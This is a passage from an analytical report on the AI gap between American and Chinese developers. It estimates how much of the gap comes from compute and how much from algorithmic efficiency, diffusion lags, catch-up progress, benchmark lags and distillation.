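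Parrack gives a more extreme case in which the US has nine times as much compute as China, China puts half its compute into research, and the US matches that amount. The two countries would then use equal compute for research, but the US would have 17 times as much left for everything else.

Comparing the largest training runs is the best way to explain the difference between two particular models, since a model's capability depends on its training compute. But it is a poor measure of a developer's resources, because the size of the largest run is partly a choice. Epoch AI calculates that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. If a leader puts 10% of its compute into its largest run and a developer with a tenth as much compute puts in 50%, their largest runs differ only by a factor of two. Experiment compute is more relevant to how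 fast each developer will improve its algorithms.

### How the choice affects the rest of the estimate

Compute's share of the total gap depends only weakly on these choices. With a six-month diffusion lag and g = 3, the share is 77% for a compute gap of 6.2 and 81% for a compute gap of 11. The number of chips needed to match the leader depends on them much more, because it rises in proportion to the compute gap.

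The choice matters most when an analyst uses the compute gap to infer the algorithmic gap. Suppose other evidence shows that the total gap in effective compute is twentyfold. A compute gap of 11 leaves an algorithmic gap of 1.8, which at g = 3 corresponds to a diffusion lag of 6.5 months. A compute gap of 6.2 leaves an algorithmic gap of 3.2 and a lag of almost 13 months. The way the analyst measures chips can therefore double the apparent speed at which algorithms spread.

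Using compute figures from the wrong date can cause an error of similar size. A model reflects the compute its developer had while training it, not the compute the developer has now. At the 2.8-fold annual growth implied for the American developers, a figure six months too recent overstates the leader's compute by a factor of 1.7. An analyst should therefore measure both developers' compute at the time they trained the models being compared, and use current figures only to calculate what new chips would add.

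## Estimating how fast algorithms improve

To convert a diffusion lag of τ years into an algorithmic gap, g^τ, an analyst needs g, the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year. Epoch AI's review of software progress gives a guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Across that interval, a developer with six-month-old methods is behind by a factor of 1.4 to 7.1. If the compute gap is tenfold, compute makes up 87% of the total gap on a log scale at the bottom of the interval and 54% at the top.

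### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

People use the term "algorithmic progress" for two different rates. Frontier algorithmic progress, the g in the earlier formulas, is how much efficiency a leading developer gains in a year. Catch-up algorithmic progress is the factor by which the minimum compute needed to match an existing capability falls in a year.

In the simplest model, the two rates are equal. Suppose a model's capability y depends on its training compute C and on the quality of the methods available at the time, m(t):

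y = k ln C + m(t)

If m rises by Δm in a year, the compute needed to reach a fixed y falls by a factor of e^(Δm/k). A developer that keeps its compute fixed gains as much as if it had multiplied that compute by the same factor.

In practice the rates differ, because matching a known result is usually easier than producing a new one. A follower already knows the result is possible, can train on the outputs of the model it wants to match, and can prepare for the tests people will use to compare the two models.

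Suppose a leader improves its methods threefold a year and keeps each improvement private for six months. Other developers reduce the compute needed to match its older models twentyfold a year, partly by training on those models' outputs. Six months of private improvements give the leader a 1.7-fold algorithmic advantage. An analyst who used the catch-up rate would estimate that advantage at 4.5-fold and conclude that a restricted developer with as many chips as the leader would still be far behind. The difference comes from imitation, which doesn't help the leader move further ahead.

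The catch-up rate is the right one for estimating how long a developer with less compute must wait to reach the frontier's present level. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and access to the best methods must wait ln 10 / ln 20 years, or about nine months, at a catch-up rate of 20, and 25 months at a rate of 3. Fast catch-up progress could therefore explain much of why Chinese models' capability lag is short, even if the leaders' private methods are worth little.

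### Scaling laws with a time term

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data its developer trained it on. Ho and colleagues added time to such a formula in the 2024 paper that produced the 22,000-fold estimate mentioned earlier. To use this method, an analyst collects four numbers for each model: its parameters N, its training tokens D, its release date t in years, and its loss L, which measures how badly it predicts a fixed body of text. The analyst then fits a formula of this kind:

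L = E + a / (N e^(pt))^α + b / (D e^(qt))^β

E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model and its dataset became. The terms e^(pt) and e^(qt) let each parameter and token count for more in later years, when methods are better. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the fitted rates p and q give g = e^(p + q).

The paper found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold fall each year. After an update to the data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold, according to Epoch AI. In the fit, most of the progress came from better use of data, but small changes in the fitting procedure could reverse that result. The overall rate was less sensitive to such changes. The estimate is now historical because it covers only pre-training and ends before developers began training models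 to reason at length.

Ho and others (2025) used the simpler equation for y above, with an index of many benchmarks as the measure of capability. They estimated k from 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama family, assuming that models in the same generation shared methods and differed mainly in compute. They then calculated m for every other model and found that it rose sixfold a year, though estimates ranged from twofold to 50-fold depending on the model family used.

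Much of this uncertainty comes from k. Suppose better methods raise the index by 10 points a year. If ten times as much compute also adds 10 points, efficiency is growing tenfold a year. If it adds 20 points, efficiency is growing only 3.2-fold a year.

These models also assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given time, which is a more awkward problem for studying diffusion. They therefore estimate g with the algorithmic gap set to 1. Parker Whitfill, an economist, argued that this could bias the estimates in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than estimated. Mertens and colleagues avoid the assumption by estimating a separate effect for each developer alongside shared progress.

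### Tracking the cheapest model at each level

The other common method is to track the least compute any developer has needed to reach a given capability level. An analysis from December 2025, which Epoch AI includes in its review, did this for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. It used compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. For index levels five points apart, the author selected each model that reached the level with less compute than any earlier model that had reached it. The author then fitted a line to the logarithm of compute over time.

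The median line implied that the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. An average of the lines, weighted by the author's judgement, implied nearly 60-fold. The individual lines ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, and some rested on only two models. After considering other evidence, the author settled on 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

As a check, the author compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with an eleventh of the training compute. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, and it generated about seven times as many tokens on the index's tests. Generating those extra tokens takes compute, which offsets part of the saving in training.

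One critic argued that the results depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less compute without any real advance. The author repeated the analysis without these two models and found a weighted average of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold. The critic accepted that this objection was wrong but still thought the wide spread of results made the method unreliable. The author replied that most of the low results were still above threefold.

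The critic also pointed out that developers increasingly train for popular benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data. Both would make measured progress faster than real progress, and the author accepted both points. They disagreed more about reasoning models. The author counted training for reasoning as real algorithmic progress and thought the extra cost of running such models was usually too small to matter. The critic replied that this cost matters for tasks that are only just worth giving to an AI.

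The author included distilled models because developers will use existing models to train new ones. This is reasonable for measuring catch-up, but it makes the result a poor estimate of g.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored about 66 on the index in September 2025 after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ training operations. The author predicted that a year later the least compute used to train a model that scored 65 would be 1.9 × 10²³ operations, a twentyfold fall, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. The critic predicted 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold fall, with a narrower interval of 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. Their central forecasts were therefore much closer than their argument suggested.

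It isn't clear whether either forecast came true. In September 2026, the small AI company Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it had matched the base model of the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of its compute, or half of what GPT-3 needed. That is about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, close to both forecasts. The result supports fast catch-up progress, but it doesn't settle the bet because Magic compared base models, before the further training that prepares them for tasks like those in the index.

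### Evidence on the frontier rate

Evidence that depends less on imitation gives lower rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a 2025 guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about fourfold a year. It also cites Gundlach and others, who studied the falling price of a given level of performance. After limiting the comparison to open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed about threefold a year to algorithms. Epoch AI reports that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also estimated threefold a year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 40.

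In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran a controlled experiment in which they trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. By 2025, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, a gain of about 1.9-fold a year.

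That figure is probably too low for g at a leading laboratory. The experiment left out secret methods and post-training, when developers teach a model to reason and carry out tasks. It also used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, and some innovations help more in larger training runs. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit unusually strongly from carefully chosen data, and that many design changes were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible.

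Post-training is the main reason for using a rate above threefold. Epoch AI notes that early reasoning models' gains on some science and mathematics tests were equivalent to using about ten times as much compute. It also says there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a trend, so its tenfold rate for all training is a guess.

| Estimate | What it covers | Growth per year | Interval | Algorithmic gap from a six-month lag |
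|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public pre-training methods, small models | 1.9 | None given | 1.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 (95%) | 1.7 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | 3 | 2–40 (95%) | 1.7 |
| Ho and others, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6 | 2–50 | 2.4 |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10 | 2–50 (80%) | 3.2 |
| December 2025 analysis | Catch-up | 20 | 2–200 (80%) | Unsuitable for a private lead |

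For the period before 2026, three to ten is therefore a reasonable starting range for g. The figure of 20 used in earlier calculations is better evidence about catch-up, and using it for a leader's private lead tests an extreme case.

### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

These estimates are all largely about models from before 2026, and progress may have become much faster since. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published measurements of how well the company's base models predict text in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The measure is log-perplexity, which is the same as pretraining loss. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

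GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that GPT-4 typically assigned the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and the newer model about 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on text from OpenAI's own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

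This doesn't mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast. Loss depends on effective compute, A × C, and Raschka points out that OpenAI's chart doesn't show how much compute each model used. Under a standard scaling law, the part of the loss above its minimum falls as a power of effective compute:

L − E = h (A × C)^(−γ)

For loss to fall seven times as fast, the logarithm of effective compute must grow at least seven times as fast. The new growth rate depends heavily on the old one. Effective compute for pre-training would now be growing 17-fold a year if it had been growing 1.5-fold, but more than 2,000-fold if it had been growing threefold, which is hard to believe. Dividing out the growth in physical compute then gives the contribution of algorithms. If effective compute grew 17-fold and OpenAI used five times as much physical compute, algorithms would account for a factor of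 3.4.

A backlog of research and unused compute may explain much of the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, along with compute it hadn't been able to use. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around the time of the break as the product of two years of research. If this explanation is right, an average over a longer period is a better guide. From GPT-4 in 2023 to the model with a loss of 0.76 in 2026, loss fell by roughly 0.045 a year, about twice the earlier rate.

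The flat years are also hard to interpret. A developer can use better methods to make a model cheaper instead of more capable, which would leave the loss unchanged while efficiency rose. Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. If the newer tokens are longer and so harder to predict, the chart would understate the early progress and exaggerate the later break.

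Pretraining loss also doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful attempts. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and also stressed that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

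Two broad capability indexes show no matching break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use additional output tokens. OpenAI's data is therefore good evidence that pre-training has sped up at one company, but an analyst shouldn't multiply g, or its logarithm, by seven.

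### Faster research and the value of a month's lead

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence of faster algorithmic progress. Using internal data about Anthropic's models, compute and staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the previous pace, as Lorica recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

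The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

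Doubling the pace of capability progress can raise g much more than twofold. Suppose that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, and that physical compute and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing threefold a year, so that effective compute was growing ninefold. At twice the pace, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year. If physical compute still grew only threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, so g would rise from 3 to 27. If the pace instead rose by a factor of 1.4, METR's lower figure, g would rise from 3 to about 7.

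A six-month diffusion lag would then produce a much larger algorithmic gap. The gap is 1.7 at g = 3, 2.7 at g = 7, and 5.2 at g = 27. With a tenfold compute gap, compute's share of the total falls from 81% at g = 3 to 70% at g = 7 and 58% at g = 27. A one-month lead gives a 10% efficiency advantage at g = 3 and a 32% advantage at g = 27.

After algorithmic progress speeds up, the gap widens gradually because it depends on how much the leader improved over the whole lag. If g rose from 3 to 27 three months ago, a developer six months behind has missed three months of slow progress and three of fast progress. Its algorithmic gap is 3^(1/4) × 27^(1/4) = 3.0, and it will reach 5.2 in another three months. An analyst who uses a long-run average of g just after a speed-up will underestimate the gap.

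How long the speed-up lasts depends on its cause. nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards) that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic's speed-up may therefore have come from the same move to large-scale reinforcement learning, made about a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* gives some evidence that such training matters. Three of its four measures accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived, but the fourth, which gives models few attempts and no outside tools, did not.

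If nostalgebraist is right, restricted developers could adopt the same kind of training and again improve as fast as the leader. This kind of training would also have spread slowly, since Anthropic took about a year to adopt it despite having plenty of chips and skilled researchers.

If AI assistance is causing the speed-up, a restricted developer would find it harder to copy. The developer would need AI models good enough to do research, and compute both to run them and to test their ideas. A leader can also use its strongest models before anyone else has access to them. How far compute limits such research is still uncertain. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that Anthropic's speed-up is evidence against the view that extra research labour is nearly useless without faster growth in compute. But the speed-up is compatible with compute capping progress at several times today's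 pace.

AI may also help restricted developers copy faster, by reading papers, rebuilding methods and running tests. If the leader's g rose from 3 to 27, a restricted developer would have to cut its diffusion lag from six months to two to keep the algorithmic gap at 1.7. Training a new model may take three of those six months, in which case copying ideas faster would not be enough alone.

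## Inferring the algorithmic gap from how far models lag

An analyst can infer the algorithmic gap from how far behind a restricted developer's models are. This residual method has four steps:

1. Measure the capability lag L, in years. This is how long ago the frontier reached the capability that the restricted developer has now.
2. Estimate G, the factor by which the frontier's effective compute grows in a year. It equals the yearly growth in physical compute multiplied by g.
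3. Convert the lag into a gap in effective compute, G^L.
4. Divide by the compute gap. The remainder, or residual, is the algorithmic gap.

algorithmic gap = G^L / compute gap

Suppose the leaders' physical compute grows fivefold a year and their algorithms improve threefold, so G is 15. A restricted developer with equally good algorithms and a tenth of the compute would be about 10 months behind, because effective compute takes that long to grow tenfold. Now suppose its models are only six months behind. Effective compute grows by a factor of 3.9 in six months, and dividing that by the tenfold gap in physical compute gives an algorithmic gap of 0.39, so the restricted developer's algorithms appear to be 2.6 times as efficient as the leaders'.

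Fast diffusion can't explain this surplus, because copying alone can't bring the algorithmic gap below 1. Unless one of the inputs is wrong, the developer must have inventions that the leader lacks or some other advantage, such as training on the outputs of stronger models.

Small changes in the inputs have large effects on the estimated gap. The table shows the restricted developer's apparent efficiency as a multiple of the leader's when it is six months behind. A figure below 1 means the leader is more efficient.

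| Yearly growth in frontier effective compute | Compute gap of 3.5 | Compute gap of 10 | Compute gap of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (compute 3×, algorithms 3×) | 1.2 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| 15 (compute 5×, algorithms 3×) | 0.9 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 50 (compute 5×, algorithms 10×) | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

None of these inputs is extreme. Parrack's ratio between two individual laboratories is 3.5, and 18 is the top of Pilz and Khan's interval for the leading five developers in each country. If the frontier has recently doubled its pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, G would rise from 15 to 225. A six-month lag would then mean a fifteenfold gap in effective compute. If the compute gap were tenfold, the leader would be 1.5 times as efficient as the follower.

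The growth rate and the compute gap must also refer to the same kind of compute. If an analyst compares two companies' total compute, G should include the growth of total compute, not the growth of compute used in the largest training runs.

### Measuring the lag

The lag in the formula is the time since the frontier reached the restricted developer's present level. A forward-looking lag is the time the restricted developer will need to reach the frontier's present level. It depends on forecasts, including of chip supply, so an analyst shouldn't use it to infer how efficient the developer is today.

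In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated how far Moonshot's Kimi K3 lagged American models in July 2026. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Kimi K3 matched what American models had achieved about 1.5 months earlier. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), it was about 5.3 months behind. The blogger expected Chinese models to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the ECI in March 2027, 11 months after its launch.

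With a tenfold compute gap and G = 15, the implied surplus is 7.1 if the lag is 1.5 months and 3.0 if it is 5.3 months. The same model therefore appears more than twice as efficient on the index that gives the shorter lag.

The two indexes weight tasks differently. Artificial Analysis gives 58% of the weight to agentic tasks and short coding problems, which suit Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 beat the best American models then on sale in a test of front-end coding. The ECI uses a statistical fit rather than hand-picked weights. It estimates from the results how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then finds the ability score that best explains a model's results across all of them. The benchmarks behind Kimi K3's score included FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which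 it did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

The ECI is a better guide to general capability, but it isn't precise. scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the interval spans almost four months of progress. At G = 15, that much progress is a factor of 2.3 in effective compute.

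Other measurements mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026), which tests models for the US government, published an evaluation in May that put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. By contrast, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that Kimi K3 had cut the gap to a couple of weeks, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

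| Models and test | Lag in months | Apparent surplus (G = 15, compute gap of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| Best open-weight models, ECI, from January 2026 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Kimi K3, ECI, July 2026 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| Chinese models, ECI, average for 2023–2025 | 7 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, US government tests, April 2026 | 8 | 1.6 |

The four-month figure for open-weight models, also from Epoch AI, shows why a lag in months can mislead. The average gap was 8 ECI points, which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Both figures can be right if the frontier rose unusually fast in early 2026, but effective compute would probably also have grown faster than usual, and G = 15 would be too low for those months. An analyst can avoid the problem by converting points directly into effective compute. If 14 points correspond to a factor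 of 15, then 8 points correspond to a factor of 4.7, and the surplus is 2.1 instead of 4.1.

Mowshowitz made a similar observation in *On Kimi K3*. He guessed that the model was about six months behind, a shorter lag than earlier Chinese models had, but thought that each month now contained more progress.

OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since July, so Kimi K3's lag at launch is an outdated estimate of China's lag. The lag may also be growing as the US cuts off access to chips and American models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the lag could reach nine months, which would reduce the surplus to 1.3.

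### The claim of a four- to sevenfold surplus

After visiting 14 Chinese AI and robotics laboratories, Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter Exponential View concluded that Chinese laboratories get four to seven times as much intelligence from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict. Huxiu published their essay in Chinese as *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026).

Azhar and Petrovic estimated that China had about an eighth of America's deployed AI compute at the start of 2026, roughly what the US had two years earlier. Since Chinese companies use perhaps half of it to serve customers, the compute left for training was close to the American level of mid-2023. If capability depended only on compute, Chinese models should have been at least two years behind. They put the actual lag at six to eight months and attributed the difference to efficiency.

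Their prediction of a two-year lag holds training efficiency constant, as the essay states. But efficiency has risen for everyone. A Chinese developer with 2023 levels of compute can use newer methods, and even one that invented nothing would have learned much of what others had found since then. The expected lag should therefore have been shorter than two years.

If an eightfold gap corresponds to two years, American compute grew 2.8-fold a year. Counting only that growth, a lag of six to eight months corresponds to a factor of 1.7 to 2.0. Dividing the eightfold gap by that factor gives a surplus of 4.0 to 4.8, at the lower end of the published range. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the surplus falls to between 1.9 and 2.7.

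The adjustment for serving customers may also be too large. Azhar and Petrovic estimated that Chinese models processed about 9,000 trillion tokens in February 2026, or about 300 trillion a day. The Chinese publisher added a note that the official count for March was 140 trillion a day. American companies also use much of their compute to serve customers (about half, in OpenAI's case), so the current ratio of training compute may be no higher than eight.

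### Comparing pairs of models

An analyst can also compare two models whose training compute is roughly known, without estimating everything their developers own. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1 suit this comparison because both are early reasoning models and they came out about a month apart. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, and guesses that OpenAI used about 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. R1 scored 139.3 on the ECI and o1 scored 142.7. At the exchange rate of 14 points for a factor of 15 in effective compute, o1's lead corresponds to 1.9 times as much effective compute. OpenAI used about ten times as much physical compute, so R1 looks 5.2 times as efficient.

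Some of that difference is due to the age of the base models. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which came out seven months before DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1. At g = 3, seven months of ordinary progress accounts for a factor of 1.9, leaving a surplus of 2.7. The compute estimate for o1 is also speculative. If OpenAI used half as much compute as estimated, the surplus would be only 1.4.

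A pair of models from the summer of 2025 has better compute figures. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, 11 days after Alibaba released a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. Epoch AI estimates that training each model took just under 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Alibaba's model scored 5.6 points higher, which makes it look three times as efficient. However, OpenAI may have kept its best methods out of a model that anyone could download.

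Epoch AI's figures also suggest that some of the apparent efficiency comes from work that the compute estimates don't count. The April and July versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B have the same estimated compute, but the July version scored six points higher. Alibaba must have gained those points through further training, which either used too little compute to change the estimate or used compute that the estimate leaves out. That training may also have used data from stronger models.

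Estimates of the algorithmic gap can vary widely if the two models compared are badly chosen. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 100 times the figure for Alibaba's model, but Grok 4 scored only two points higher. From this pair, Alibaba would appear to be nearly 70 times as efficient as a leading American developer. But Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so the comparison is weak evidence about American developers in general.

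### Whether DeepSeek's low cost was on trend

*On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued in January 2025 that the roughly $6 million DeepSeek reported spending on V3's training run was about what one should have expected, though many people took it as proof that DeepSeek was far more efficient than American companies. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. If the cost of a given capability falls about fourfold a year, a model as good as Sonnet should have cost three to four times less by the time DeepSeek trained V3. Amodei judged that V3 was also worse than the American models by about a factor of two on the scaling curve. V3 could therefore cost about eight times less than Sonnet without DeepSeek being ahead of the trend.

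This argument is right that comparing a new model with an old one is misleading, because the comparison measures progress over time as well as any difference between the developers. But its conclusion depends on the rate of progress. If costs only halved each year, the trend would explain about a fourfold saving, and DeepSeek would deserve credit for the rest.

Matching the trend was an achievement for DeepSeek, given its restricted compute, because it had to learn or reinvent most of what the leaders knew. Amodei's argument is therefore consistent with a short diffusion lag. He credited DeepSeek with innovations in V3 and noted that a Chinese company had never before been the first to demonstrate the expected fall in cost.

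The cost of a single run also leaves out experiments. Amodei cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. He also described V3 as close to American models seven to 10 months older. With G = 15, that lag is a 4.9- to 9.5-fold gap in effective compute. Dividing by a two- to threefold compute gap gives an algorithmic gap of 1.6 to 4.8, which would make the American companies more efficient. These figures are rough, and Amodei, as a competitor and a supporter of export controls, had reasons to play down DeepSeek's efficiency. But they show how much of DeepSeek's reputation for efficiency comes from counting only its final training run.

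### What 809 models reveal

Mertens and colleagues also used their regression on 809 models to estimate how much of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores each factor explains. Compute explained 32% across the whole sample and 45% among major developers. Shared progress explained 3–10%, depending on the sample. The developer's identity explained 14–34%, and another 32–47% was specific to the individual model.

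Compute mattered much more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues broke down the performance of the best model from the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best from the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. They based their summary figure of 80–90% on these results. The growth in compute alone was enough to explain the whole improvement between the two models.

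The study's estimate that compute for top models grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 may be too high. Meta used about 8 × 10²³ operations to train Llama 2 70B, so if the factor compares that model with GPT-4.5, GPT-4.5 would have taken about 4 × 10²⁷. This is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a later and very large model. A smaller figure for GPT-4.5 would lower the share attributed to compute and raise the share attributed to methods.

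Methods mattered far more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on the test fell 50-fold during the period, and including small developers raises this to 8,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues attribute the savings about equally to progress that all developers shared and to techniques particular to individual companies. They estimate that Microsoft, which specialised in small models, was about 60 times as efficient as a typical small developer, while DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient. Efficiency varied by a similar amount, 41-fold, between models within companies.

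In these results, the 80–90% figure describes how much compute contributes to one model's score, not how much of America's lead over China it explains. If two developers used the same amount of compute, compute might explain 88% of each model's performance but none of the difference between them.

The study gives some evidence on diffusion. All developers shared a 7.5-fold gain over about 19 months (measured between the midpoints of the first and last periods), or roughly 3.5-fold a year, so much of the progress in methods reached developers in general within the period studied. But large differences between companies remained, so either diffusion was incomplete or some companies kept inventing methods that others lacked.

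The regression can't show how long a particular method took to spread. Each of its three periods lasts 9 to 12 months, so an innovation that took six months to reach Chinese developers could look the same as one that spread in a week. It also gives each company a single level of efficiency for the whole sample, which would hide any catching up by DeepSeek.

The regression and the residual method disagree where they can be compared. The residual method usually makes Chinese developers look more efficient than the leaders, while the regression estimates that OpenAI is 1.9 to 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek. The regression's data end in March 2025, and DeepSeek may have improved relative to OpenAI since then. Even so, the evidence doesn't establish which side is more efficient.

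### Benchmark training and unreleased models

A surplus can appear because a restricted developer's models do better on tests than in use. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, and scaling01 noted that 24 of them tested vision or agentic tasks. None tested long documents or cyber security. The British and American governments' institutes tested its cyber skills and found it well below the latest frontier models (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

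Private tests are useful here because developers can't train for them. A commenter on *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* pointed out that two of the largest gaps between DeepSeek V4 and its American rivals were on tests that CAISI keeps private. The obvious explanation is that DeepSeek tuned its model to public benchmarks. The commenter also suggested that the results might be biased, since CAISI is an American agency and only it can run these tests. If the private tests are accurate and the lag is eight months instead of six, the surplus in the worked example falls from 2.6 to 1.6.

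The chip counts used to estimate the compute gap also include chips that leaders use for models the public can't yet test. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. If a leader typically uses its models internally for six weeks and a restricted developer releases its own at once, a measured lag of six months means a true lag of almost seven and a half months. That reduces the surplus to 1.9. scaling01 suspected that Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models, partly because of legal uncertainty about dangerous capabilities.

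### Distillation

Distillation could account for the whole surplus, but the evidence behind Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving is patchy. After DeepSeek trained some of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, they matched models with several times their pre-training compute on a science test, and models with orders of magnitude more on a mathematics test. Olmo 3, a fully open model, beat the best open models of its size while using a sixth as much training text. Distillation was only one part of its training recipe, so the sixfold reduction is an upper limit on what distillation saved.

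Distilling a model doesn't take much data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil R1, and Epoch AI calculates that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But the results get worse as the distilled model gets smaller relative to the original. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

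American officials believe the practice is widespread. In September 2026, the FBI and two other US agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies had bought bulk subscriptions to American models and trained on the outputs since 2024 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. In November, a joint congressional report concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Neither allegation includes an estimate of how much compute the companies saved.

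Chinese developers have also made gains in efficiency. Brendan Burke, an analyst whom Osmonbekov interviewed, credited them with algorithms that make attention about ten times less complex to compute. This doesn't make training ten times as efficient, because attention is only part of a model's computation and its share is largest for long texts.

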